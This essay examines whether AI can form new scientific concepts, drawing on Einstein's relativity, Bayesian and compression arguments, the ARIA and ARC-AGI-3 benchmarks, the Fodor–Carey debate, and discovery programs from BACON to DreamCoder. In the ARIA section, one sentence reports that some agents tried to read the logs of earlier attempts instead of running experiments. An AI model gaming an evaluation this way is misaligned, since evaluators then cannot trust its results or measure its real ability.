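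By 1912 Einstein had a theory of gravity for static (unchanging) fields, in which gravity bends light and slows clocks. That summer he realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help. Grossmann knew of the Riemann tensor, an array of quantities that measures curvature, and the two derived from it a candidate theory that was nearly correct. They dropped it because it seemed not to reproduce Newton's law for weak, static fields, as any successor had to.

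Duhem's point applies here too. The candidate had been fine, but Einstein had wrongly assumed that in a weak static field only the part of the geometry concerned with time would vary, while space stayed flat. Historians still debate how much other worries, such as the conservation of energy, contributed to the decision to reject the candidate. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann instead published the *Entwurf* ("sketch") equations, which Einstein built from physical requirements and which had no clear geometric meaning.

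That year, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso also worked out what the new equations implied for Mercury. They got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. Einstein knew about this failure and kept the theory for two more years. He gave it up in the autumn of 1915, after finding that it also mishandled rotation and that his argument for its uniqueness was flawed. In November he sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The paper of 18 November derived Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and the one of 25 November contained the final equations:

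*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ.

The left side of Einstein's field equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. Einstein misjudged a theory twice: he dropped a good candidate after it failed one check, and he kept a bad one after it failed another. He corrected both mistakes because he kept re-examining the assumptions behind the checks.

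### The theory that nobody has stated

Bayes's rule is the standard method for revising beliefs given new evidence. The reasoner gives each theory a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that theory is true (the theory's *likelihood*), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose an astronomer is 90% confident that a hidden planet explains Mercury's excess precession and 10% confident that a modified force law does. These numbers, and those that follow, are invented. If the planet exists, each eclipse search has a 20% chance of missing it. If the modified law is correct, there is a 1% chance that the Moon's orbit would look as normal as it does.

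| Evidence so far | Hidden planet | Modified force law |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's excess only | 90% | 10% |
| One search finds nothing | 64% | 36% |
| A second search finds nothing | 26% | 74% |
| The Moon's orbit looks normal | 97% | 3% |

After two searches have failed to find the planet, the astronomer is more confident that it exists than when she began. Her arithmetic is correct, but the planet now looks good only because its one competitor made the evidence even less probable. Any long enough series of observations is improbable in detail, so the probability of just 3.7% that her theories, between them, gave the evidence is worrying only if some other theory would have made it more probable.

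She can try to be more careful by setting aside 20% at the start for "something nobody has stated" and dividing the other 80% between the planet and the force law in the same nine-to-one ratio. To update, she needs the likelihood of the evidence under the unstated theory. If it is 1, her belief in the unstated theory rises from 20% to 87%. If it is 0.01, her belief falls to about 6%. She has no basis for choosing between these likelihoods, because a theory that nobody has stated makes no predictions about eclipses or the Moon. Even if she reached 87%, she would have learned only that she should look for a new theory, and Bayes's rule cannot give her the idea of curved space.

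In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, proposed a way around this that works in principle. He put every possible computer program on the list and gave shorter programs higher starting probabilities. The list then includes any theory that a computer can express, whether or not anyone has thought of it. But no computer can do the full calculation, since there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. A practical system can compare only the candidates it has managed to generate. It can detect that they are all doing badly, but producing a better one is a separate ability.

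### Why a patch can win at first

Preferring short programs is one version of an idea called *minimum description length*. The best theory is the one that minimises

length of the theory + length of the data that it leaves unexplained.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that writing down Newton's theory takes 500 bits and writing down Mercury's unexplained excess takes 100. Adding a hidden planet takes 60 bits, for its mass and orbit, and accounts for the excess. A theory of curved space and time also accounts for it, but takes 900 bits. The totals are 600 bits for Newton's theory alone, 560 with the planet and 900 for the new theory, so adding the planet gives the shortest description, 340 bits shorter than the new theory.

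Now suppose that other anomalies turn up, each needing its own 60-bit patch in the old theory, while the new theory covers them without any extra bits. With six anomalies, the patched theory takes 860 bits and is still shorter than the new one, but with seven it takes 920 and is longer. Many of general relativity's successes came after 1915, including the bending of starlight, measured during the 1919 eclipse. This is why a machine looking for the shortest account might have preferred Vulcan, as Zahavy points out in his argument against treating discovery as compression.

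The failed searches for Vulcan would weaken that preference, since the patch then needs more bits to explain why nobody can see the planet. The result also depends on the language used to write the theories. Einstein's equations are very short for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces, which mathematicians had been studying since the 1850s. Most of the 900 bits in the example would be used to teach that mathematics to a reader who doesn't know it. A new concept can therefore make a theory look long until people have other uses for the concept.

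The patched theory isn't always shorter than its replacement at first, either. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, discusses the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and found nothing. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and supposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether, and at first both accounts fitted the experiments about equally well. Einstein's had only two postulates and was arguably shorter from the beginning, but accepting it meant giving up the idea that time is the same for everyone. Djajadikerta also warns that simplicity is not enough. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model, in which electrons sit in a ball of positive charge, was wrong even though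 it was simple and fitted what physicists knew at the time.

A system can also predict well without finding any law to give up. Djajadikerta describes a model that researchers trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planetary orbits accurately, but the researchers found that it had learned a patchwork of statistical regularities and no representation of gravity. If the training data included Mercury's excess, such a model could presumably absorb it as one more regularity, and its predictions would not show that Mercury was unusual.

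### Worlds with invented laws

One way to test whether a model can learn laws that contradict what it knows is to build a simulated world with different laws. The model can't look them up, because they don't hold anywhere else. ARIA, a British research funding agency, reports such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Its staff built five worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. About five hidden rules govern each world, and experiments there turn out quite differently from the same experiments on Earth.

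Their system, Albert, is a language model that plays several roles in a loop to explore a world with three to six simulated instruments. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, and designs experiments to test them. A Director chooses an experiment, a Technician carries it out, and the results go back to the Theorist. If the records grow too long, a Chronicler condenses them. The loop ends when the Director judges that Albert has found all the rules, or after 24 hours.

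The results varied a lot between worlds. In the causal world, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds included some rules that no model ARIA tried could find. Even so, scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

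ARIA scored models generously, counting each model's best run out of three in each world and deducting nothing for false rules. A model could submit a true rule alongside several wrong ones without losing points, which matters for a test of whether models give up bad ideas. Partly correct rules, however, earned no credit. Other language models did the grading, although people checked many of their decisions. ARIA also had to isolate the runs from each other, because some agents had tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments.

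GPT-5.5 worked out a complete set of chemical rules unlike Earth's by experiment, which is good evidence against the view that a language model can only find laws close to ones it has read. The results are weaker evidence about giving up a well-tested rule, because a model that expects a strange world has little reason to rely on Earth's physics to begin with. The failures in physics and genetics are also ambiguous, since the model may have kept applying familiar laws or may have found five interacting rules hard to work out. Luchins's control would help separate these explanations. If models easily found five equally complex rules that matched Earth's, their trouble with the altered ones would look like fixation.

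### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the buttons do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels often add rules or show that an earlier guess was wrong. The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, so trying everything at random earns very little. People can solve all the games. The best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 scored 0.50% after a later rescoring.

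ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to see how two models from that spring were failing. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while relying on the false theory that a click teleported the active character. The level could be finished despite this mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus turned its mistake into a firmer theory, that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered. Its early success had given it apparently good evidence for a false rule, much as Luchins's practice problems had for his participants.

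GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but did not commit to it, and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Both models often mistook an unfamiliar game for a famous one. Dropping ideas more readily might have helped Opus, but it would not have helped GPT-5.5, and it did not help DeepSeek-R1 on the OMEGA problems.

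Some of this confusion came from the *harness*, the software that shows a model each new frame, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the official harness kept GPT-5.6 Sol's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. A player who can't remember why she believed something will find it hard to tell whether new evidence counts against it, so GPT-5.5's drifting may have been partly a memory problem.

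According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that leaving out company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It has since published results from both setups. Its *standard harness* gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the visible notes the model writes. The *provider adapter* also uses the model developer's own features to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

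| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The table shows the best scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private. The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Astra score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises this comparison for mixing the two harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, a very large change.

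The adapter's figure seems more appropriate for a comparison with people. Human testers had no notes or code, but they remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. The adapter does not reveal any of the games' rules. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It also scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting off, so remembering earlier work seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

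Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. A copy of ARC Prize's *Results* from 22 November 2026 lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The listing does not specify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. Some smaller models released that autumn still score below 3%.

It is now hard to defend the claim that language models cannot form a theory of an unfamiliar system, notice that it fails and replace it. But the rules in these games are easier to give up than Newton's. The player has believed them for only a few minutes, and the game responds to every action in a fixed way, so a failed prediction usually means the player's theory is wrong. By contrast, astronomers who failed to see Vulcan could blame the Sun's glare. ARC Prize notes that the games have closed-ended mechanics and goals,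 and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Tests with models trained only on old texts come closer to the historical problem, since their training data includes hundreds of books that take Newton's law for granted. Researchers could also adapt ARIA's method and build pairs of simulated solar systems. In both, a familiar law of gravity would fit thousands of observations before one planet began to drift. The drift would come from a hidden planet in one system and from a small change in the law in the other. The model would have to choose its own observations to find out which system it was in. Always keeping the law, or always abandoning it at the first anomaly, would give the wrong answer in one of the two systems.

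## Is every new idea a recombination of old ones?

Einstein built general relativity largely from existing ideas, such as the equality of inertial and gravitational mass and the geometry of curved spaces. One could call the theory a recombination of these ideas, or one could say that nobody had previously thought of matter bending space and time. The choice matters because a common argument for the deficiency claim is that neural networks only recombine what is in their training data, while great scientists do something more.

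### The span of existing ideas

In 2024 Jeffrey Heninger, who has written about AI for the research group AI Impacts, made an unusually explicit version of this argument. He borrows the term *span* from algebra, where the span of some vectors is everything you can make by stretching them and adding them together. By analogy, the span of a set of ideas is everything you can make by recombining those ideas or parts of them. Heninger argues that humans sometimes add ideas from outside the existing span, that a neural network only ever recombines its inputs, and that networks therefore can't do everything humans have done.

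He begins his case for the human ability with the origin of thought. At one time nothing in the world had any thoughts, so the span of ideas was empty. So some organism must later have had a thought that was not a recombination of earlier ones.

He also gives the recent example of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Until the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other and no shared language. They typically used a few hundred gestures with family and friends. In 1977 the government enrolled 40 children in a school for the deaf, and by 1983 there were 400. The teachers knew no sign language and tried to teach lip-reading, which failed. By 1986 pupils and teachers still had no common language, so the school asked an American linguist for help. She found that the children had invented their own language, with verb conjugation and some very unusual grammar. Heninger thinks a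 few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under ten years by searching through possible gestures.

He bases his claim about networks on their architecture. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and puts the results through a simple function. Many layers can produce a very sophisticated combination of the inputs, but in his view it is still a combination. He notes that biological neurons have complicated internal dynamics and connect in loops, but says nobody knows how brains do better.

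Chess programs are an awkward case for Heninger because they play good strategies that human players had neglected, such as pushing the pawn at the edge of the board in the middle of the game. He replies that such a strategy recombines moves rather than known strategies. There are far more sequences of moves than known strategies, and a fast program can search them directly. But he recognizes that if every creative act can be replaced by a search through some larger set, being limited to recombination doesn't restrict a machine much. He answers that for something like the invention of language, the right larger set may be too hard to identify, too big to search, or nonexistent.

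### What counts as combining?

Scaling and adding the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives every vector of the form (*a*, *b*, 0), and together these make up a flat plane. The vector (0, 0, 1) points out of that plane, so scaling and adding the first two can't produce it. If ideas combined in this way, Heninger's conclusion about networks would follow.

Other ways of combining things are much less restrictive. Stretching and adding a variable *x* and the constants gives only expressions of the form *a* + *bx*, whose graphs are straight lines. Multiplying *x* by itself gives *x*², which no such expression equals. Multiplying by *x* again gives *x*³, which no weighted sum of 1, *x* and *x*² equals. Every higher power is likewise not a weighted sum of the lower ones, even though *x* and the constants are still the only ingredients.

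The "simple function" in each layer of a network has a similar effect. A common choice, *r*, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Then *r*(*x*) + *r*(−*x*) equals *x* without its sign. Its graph is a V, which you can't make by stretching and adding straight lines. Without a function like *r*, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, and the picture of the plane would be accurate.

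Addition and multiplication also have limits, since no polynomial equals the sine of *x* everywhere. A small programming language, however, can express anything a computer can compute. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can imitate every other machine of its kind, and Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, note that some machines with this power need fewer than two dozen rules. Every computable function is therefore a recombination of a few fixed primitives. If this counts as recombination, saying that "networks only recombine" does not rule out anything a computer could produce, including a paper on general relativity.

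Heninger could reply that he means combinations of ideas, and that symbols are easy to recombine. This reply has some merit. The philosopher Toby Ord (2024) points out in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, yet the theory goes well beyond the Bible's ideas. Evolution is another of his examples. A genome is a string of four chemical letters, and mutation mostly changes, inserts or deletes them. Over three billion years, these changes turned single cells into animals with eyes and wings, whose bodies were new even though their genomes used the same four letters.

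The first thought was presumably also a new thing made by rearranging old biological parts. Heninger puts it outside the span because he is looking at ideas, but he puts the chess program's strategy inside it because he is looking at moves. If he used the same level for both, he would put both inside the span or both outside it.

### A direction missing from the data

Ord uses geometry to define the leap beyond existing examples. Suppose someone has measured the height of the ground at several points along a straight road. Estimating the height between two of these points is *interpolation*, and estimating it further along the road, beyond the last of them, is *extrapolation*. Ord's term for estimating the height of the fields on either side is *hyperpolation*.

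With measurements at (0, 0) and (2, 0), for example, any point on the road is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that add up to one. Interpolation covers the points whose weights lie between 0 and 1, such as (1, 0), which has weights of ½ and ½. The point (4, 0) needs weights of −1 and 2, so reaching it is extrapolation. No weights give (1, 3), because it is off the road.

It may seem that measurements along a line say nothing about what lies to the side. But suppose the heights follow the formula

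cos(√(*x*² + 400)).

The 400 looks arbitrary. Replacing it with *y*² gives cos(√(*x*² + *y*²)), a circular ripple like the one around a stone dropped in a pond. The original curve is the ripple's height along a straight line 20 units from the centre. Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, so the data can't prove that the ripple is right, but it is preferable because it is simpler than the curve alone.

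Ord thought that the AI systems of 2024 lacked fundamental creativity because they were poor at hyperpolation. As a sign of this, he mentioned that general-purpose models had apparently not produced any new results in maths or science, but they have since done so.

A cruder claim, that networks only interpolate, was doubtful even earlier. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when examples have many features, a new one almost never lies between the training examples unless their number grows exponentially with the number of features. To lie between them, it must fall within the range already seen on every feature. With 1,000 training examples and 10,000 independent features, the probability of this is 999/1001 for any one feature, but only about two in a billion for all of them. An ordinary new photograph of a cat could pass this test of novelty, so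 the result refutes the claim that networks only interpolate but doesn't show that they invent anything.

Heninger saw the overlap with his own argument and drew a distinction. In most of Ord's examples, the extra dimension is given, and the solver only has to extend the pattern into it. In the cases Heninger cares about, nobody knows beforehand what the extra dimension should be. Video generators, for example, can start with a single photograph and predict the next few seconds, which Ord counts as hyperpolation into time. But they learned to do this from film clips, which already included time. The driver with the street map had a harder task, because nothing on the map suggested that the time of day mattered.

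Ord hints at how a learner might add a dimension unprompted. He suggests that someone who saw only the curve, and had never heard of a second dimension, should perhaps still propose the ripple as the simplest explanation. To do so, she would need a language that can describe a ripple.

### Did the learner have the concept all along?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept they could not already express. Rule and Piantadosi trace several versions of his argument from 1975 to 2008. Suppose an experimenter shows someone a series of objects and tells her which ones are "daxes". She guesses that a dax is anything small or red, and checks the guess against more objects. To make the guess, she must already be able to think *small or red*. The examples affect only how strongly she believes the guess. If "dax" meant something she could not build from concepts she already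 had, she could never make the right guess, however many examples she saw.

The same reasoning applies to a neural network. Its architecture determines which functions it can compute, and training only selects among them by adjusting its parameters.

Fodor also thought that most everyday words cannot be defined in simpler terms. He concluded that the concepts they express must be innate, including, notoriously, *carburetor*. Many cognitive scientists find this absurd, and in 1981 Fodor admitted that he was not convinced himself.

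Heninger and Fodor both think that combining old concepts can't take anyone beyond what those concepts express. Heninger is sure that people do get beyond it, so he infers they must be doing something other than combining concepts. Fodor infers that people never get beyond it. If he is right, machines are no more limited than humans in this respect.

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the psychologist Susan Carey (2014) disputes two of his premises, that all learning consists of testing hypotheses and that people can build new concepts only by logically combining old ones. Her main evidence is how children learn numbers. Infants can keep track of up to three individual objects and roughly compare larger collections, but neither ability lets them distinguish ten things from eleven. Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one,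 two, three, four…" while pointing at objects, but at first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means, then "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and perhaps "four". They don't understand how counting works until a year and a half to two years after learning the list.

Carey thinks the words in the memorised list serve as placeholders. The child notices that when she counts a group she already calls "three", she also stops at the word "three". She matches the order of the words to the order of the group sizes, and infers that each word means one more object than the word before it. She can then use "seven" to mean exactly seven, which neither of the systems she had as an infant could represent.

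Piantadosi and colleagues showed in 2012 that a program could reach a similar result by combination alone. It began with 15 primitives, including sets of one to four things and some logical operations. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it found a general rule for counting. If a set has one member, the program says "one". Otherwise it removes a member, counts the rest, and says the next word on the counting list. Like children, it learned the small numbers first.

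Carey replies that nobody has shown that toddlers have all this logic, and that the modellers chose the 15 useful primitives in advance. She also cites Alex, a grey parrot whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg had taught what the numbers one to six meant, and later that seven is bigger than six and eight is bigger than seven. Without any training on groups of seven or eight objects, he then chose the group that matched the word in 11 of 12 trials. Carey takes this as evidence that a learner can find a number's meaning without testing hypotheses about it. A defender of Fodor could answer that Alex must have been able to represent seven things before he could guess what "seven" meant.

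Elizabeth Spelke, another developmental psychologist, gives reasons to doubt Carey's account in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* (2011). Carey concedes that if infants turn out to have enough logic to construct the whole numbers, she would stop claiming that learning to count lets them express more than they could before.

The philosopher Georges Rey objects that children have the number concepts from the start and only later become able to use them. Carey answers that in that sense everybody is born with every concept they will ever have, including *quark*. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why one concept takes a minute to learn and another takes years.

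### Expressible and reachable

A concept is *expressible* if some combination of a learner's existing concepts would represent it. It is *reachable* if the learner could find that combination with the time and memory she has. Rey's objection concerns which concepts are expressible for children, while Carey is mainly interested in which are reachable.

The gap between the two can be enormous. Suppose a learner has 10 primitives and needs an expression 12 steps long. There are 10¹² (a trillion) candidates, and checking them all at a million a second would take more than eleven days. Now suppose the expression consists of one six-step piece used twice. There are only a million six-step pieces, so she can find the right one in a second, provided she can recognise it, perhaps because it solves a smaller problem. If she then names it, she has 11 symbols, and the full expression is one of only 11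 × 11 = 121 two-symbol expressions.

Even if she can't recognise the piece on its own, she could name each candidate in turn and try all 121 expressions with it. That takes at most 121 million trials, about 8,000 times fewer than the original search. But the saving depends on the problem, because only one in a million 12-step expressions consists of the same piece twice, and this method would be useless for most of the others.

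Naming can also overcome a limit on memory. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can hold only five symbols at once, so a concept made of six primitives doesn't fit. If the mind first names two pieces of three primitives each, it can express the concept with two symbols. They argue that humans are in this position, with primitives that can in principle express any computation but very limited time and memory. Some programs use the same effect by building libraries of named concepts.

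Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, considers a learner who generates hypotheses at random. She may come across the right hypothesis once and not see it again for a very long time. In Deigan's view, she doesn't really have the concept until she has found it and labeled it so that she can return to it. If so, she can learn the concept by testing hypotheses without already having it.

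A new concept can therefore be both a recombination and an invention. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, recalls that early mathematicians counted only positive whole numbers as numbers, and that fractions, negative numbers and others came later. A mathematician can define a half as the pair (1, 2), with suitable rules for adding, multiplying and comparing pairs. The pair is made only of whole numbers, but it solves the equation 2*x* = 1, which no whole number does.

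The Nicaraguan children may have built their grammar by recombination. Evolution may have given them strong preferences about how to combine signs, and each sign or construction that the group adopted became a piece for others to build on. Heninger is probably right that they could not have found a grammar by trying gestures at random, and their success is good evidence that humans search far more effectively than that. But it doesn't show that the grammar was beyond what they could reach by combining what they started with.

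### Searching for new rules

Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, draws a similar line in his formal account of Boden's theory. He describes a creative system with three sets of rules:

- *R* determines which ideas belong to a style or field.
- *T* is the creator's own technique for moving from one idea to the next.
- *E* determines which ideas are valuable.

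An idea can satisfy *R* and still be out of reach for a given *T*. An expert organist and a beginner may both know the rules for harmonising a hymn tune in the style of Bach, but only the expert can do it at sight. The beginner needs a better technique rather than new rules of harmony.

In this scheme, transformational creativity means changing *R* or *T*. Both are strings of symbols, so a creator can search through possible rules much as she searches through ideas, keeping a change if it leads to valuable ideas she could not reach before. Transformation is therefore exploration of a space of rules. Heninger's reply about chess was a special case of this argument, because it redescribed inventing a strategy as searching through moves.

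The equivalence follows partly from Wiggins's starting assumption of a universe that contains every possible concept. The higher search may also be impractical, as trying out descriptions of the chessboard at random would be. If there are a trillion possible sets of rules and each needs a thousand trials, testing them all takes 10¹⁵ trials. Wiggins does describe one shortcut. When a creator's technique produces a valuable idea that breaks the rules, she can widen the rules to admit it. He doesn't specify exactly how she should change them.

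So the claim that neural networks can only express recombinations of old ideas is false if recombining means stretching and adding. If recombining includes everything a program can do, the claim sets no limit on what networks can express beyond the limits of programs in general. Rule and Piantadosi give their readers a new concept in one sentence: *fierljeppen* is a Dutch sport in which people vault across a canal on a pole. A language model can also use the word after reading that sentence. If a model can work with a concept once someone has explained it, its earlier failure to come up with the concept unaided was a failure of search.

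A weaker version of the claim still holds. A particular model, given its training and computing budget, may be unable to find the useful piece, or to work out which larger set to search, until a human points to it. Experimenters can measure this by giving smaller and smaller hints and recording how much computing the model needs with each. Humans have the same difficulty. By Carey's count, mathematicians had been developing formal logic for 2,000 years before anyone used it to construct the whole numbers.

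## How can a machine make a new concept?

A program that builds new concepts by combining old ones has to propose combinations and decide which to keep. Proposing them is easy, since a computer can keep combining symbols indefinitely. Researchers have been writing such programs since the 1970s, and the programs differ mainly in how they decide what to keep and in how much of each new concept was already built into the language they started with.

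### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, which Pat Langley developed with Herbert Simon and others from the late 1970s, looks for laws in tables of numbers. Its main rules are simple:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, report a law.
- If two quantities rise together, define a new quantity by dividing one by the other.
- If one rises while the other falls, define a new quantity by multiplying them.

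Each new quantity becomes another column, and the rules apply again. The table shows the result for three idealised planets, where *D* is a planet's distance from the Sun and *P* is the time it takes to orbit it.

| *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON divides them. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 in every row, as Kepler's third law of planetary motion requires.

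The programmers had done much of the work by choosing the two columns, removing the noise from the numbers, and writing rules that lead quickly to products and powers. Kepler had to extract the distances from observations made on a moving Earth, and nobody had told him to compare distance and period. Yulin Qin and Simon later gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers were, and four of them found the law. So an ordinary person has a fair chance of finding the law once somebody has chosen the right two columns.

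A later version, BACON.4, could also give objects a property that nobody had measured. Suppose three wires carry currents of 2, 3 and 5 amps when connected to one battery, and 4, 6 and 10 amps when connected to another. The program stores 2, 3 and 5 as a hidden property of the wires, which physicists call conductance. Dividing each wire's current from the first battery by its stored value gives 1 every time, because the values were taken from those currents. Doing the same with the second battery gives 2 every time, which the definition did not guarantee. The property is worth keeping because it also works for currents that weren't used to define it.

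### AM and the language it was written in

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets and lists, rather than with data to explain. It also had some 250 rules of thumb for altering concepts and rating how interesting the results were. Each concept's definition was a short program written in Lisp.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later gave an example of how this worked. Two lists are equal if their first items match and the rest of the lists are also equal. If AM deletes the requirement about first items, the test accepts any two lists of the same length, which brings AM close to the idea of a number. AM went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, so it collected the numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that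 every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but it produced little of interest after that.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's published account of AM with what they could learn of the program itself. They argued that the account made AM look more systematic than it was, and they suspected that some of its rules suited particular discoveries too well. The same year, Lenat and Brown offered a different explanation of AM's success. They argued that Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small edit to a short Lisp definition often yields another meaningful mathematical concept. This method worked much less well when Lenat tried to have a successor program improve its own rules of thumb, because those rules took many more lines of Lisp and most small edits ruined them.

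Much of the credit for AM's discoveries therefore belongs to the language rather than the program, because AM was choosing among edits that were unusually likely to be good. The discoveries are still real, since mathematicians also inherit a notation in which small changes tend to mean something. But Boden's point that choosing the right rule to break is harder than breaking one applies less in a language where breaking a rule so often produces something useful.

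### Inventing "parent"

Other programs keep a new concept if it makes their theory shorter. In inductive logic programming, the learner gets some known relations and some examples, and searches for logical rules that explain the examples. Logicians call a relation such as "is the mother of" a *predicate*, so *predicate invention* means introducing a relation that appears in neither the known facts nor the examples. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, use the standard illustration, in which a program that knows only "mother" and "father" has to learn "grandparent". Without invention it needs four rules:

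- A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of C and C is the mother of B.
- A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of C and C is the father of B.
- A is a grandparent of B if A is the father of C and C is the mother of B.
- A is a grandparent of B if A is the father of C and C is the father of B.

With an invented relation, *inv*, it needs three:

- A is a grandparent of B if A is *inv* of C and C is *inv* of B.
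- A is *inv* of B if A is the mother of B.
- A is *inv* of B if A is the father of B.

Cropper and Morel measure length by counting statements of the form "A is the mother of B", which gives twelve for the first version and seven for the second. The invented relation, *inv*, means "parent", and it shortens programs more when it is reused. Learning "great-grandparent" from scratch would take eight rules and 32 statements, but a program that already has *inv* needs one more rule, with four statements.

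Sometimes the learner can't state an answer without a new term. Cropper and Morel asked their program, Poppi, to learn to move a robot 16 squares to the right, with at most five conditions in a rule, so one rule can cover only five steps. Poppi can define a new predicate, *inv*, as four steps and the whole journey as four uses of *inv*. On problems like this it did far better than Popper, an otherwise similar program that can't invent predicates.

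Allowing invention also gives the program more possibilities to search. On a set of puzzles where a new predicate didn't help, Poppi was usually slower than Popper. Finding a duplicate in a list took Poppi 91 seconds on average, compared with 48 for Popper. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) lists when to invent a symbol, how to invent it and how to judge its quality as open questions. Even a good invention gets a label like *inv*, which doesn't describe its meaning. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to suggest better names.

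### Building a library

A programmer who keeps typing the same few lines will eventually turn them into a function and give it a name. *Library learning* automates this. Suppose a fragment of five symbols appears in eight programs. Writing it out each time takes 40 symbols. If the library stores it once (five symbols) and each program calls it by name (one symbol each), the total is 13.

| Uses of the fragment | Written out | Named |
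|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 40 | 13 |

A fragment used only once takes less space without a name. The table also leaves out that every name in the library adds an option to consider at each step of every later search.

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a program of the same name that alternates between solving problems and improving its library of functions. In its "wake" phase, it searches for short programs that solve a set of tasks, and a neural network suggests which functions to try first. Two "sleep" phases follow. In one, it looks for fragments that its solutions share and adds the useful ones to the library. In the other, it generates random programs from the new library and trains the network on them to predict when each function is likely to help.

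Two solutions rarely contain exactly the same fragment, so DreamCoder also rewrites them in equivalent forms to find what they have in common. Its concepts build on each other. On list problems, it found a function that picks the largest number in a list, used it to define one that picks the *n*th largest, and used that to sort. On physics formulas, it started with arithmetic and general list operations and built up a vocabulary of vectors, and then a general form for forces that weaken with the square of the distance.

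Some later systems do the compression much faster. Another, LILO (2023), has a language model write the solutions and then give each library function a readable name and description. In tests, these descriptions helped the model use the functions to solve further problems. A descriptive name therefore does more than save symbols, at least for a solver trained on what people wrote about similar things.

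A library learner can score a concept only by how much it shortens solutions the learner has already found. If the learner can't solve any of the tasks without the concept, it has no solutions to shorten. DreamCoder therefore needs some easy tasks in the set, and its developers chose the tasks.

### Features that nobody named

Neural networks form new quantities without writing definitions. Take a lamp with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. Write *a* and *b* for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* gives the right answer in all four cases. But a network with one middle layer can compute

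*r*(*a* + *b*) − 2*r*(*a* + *b* − 1),

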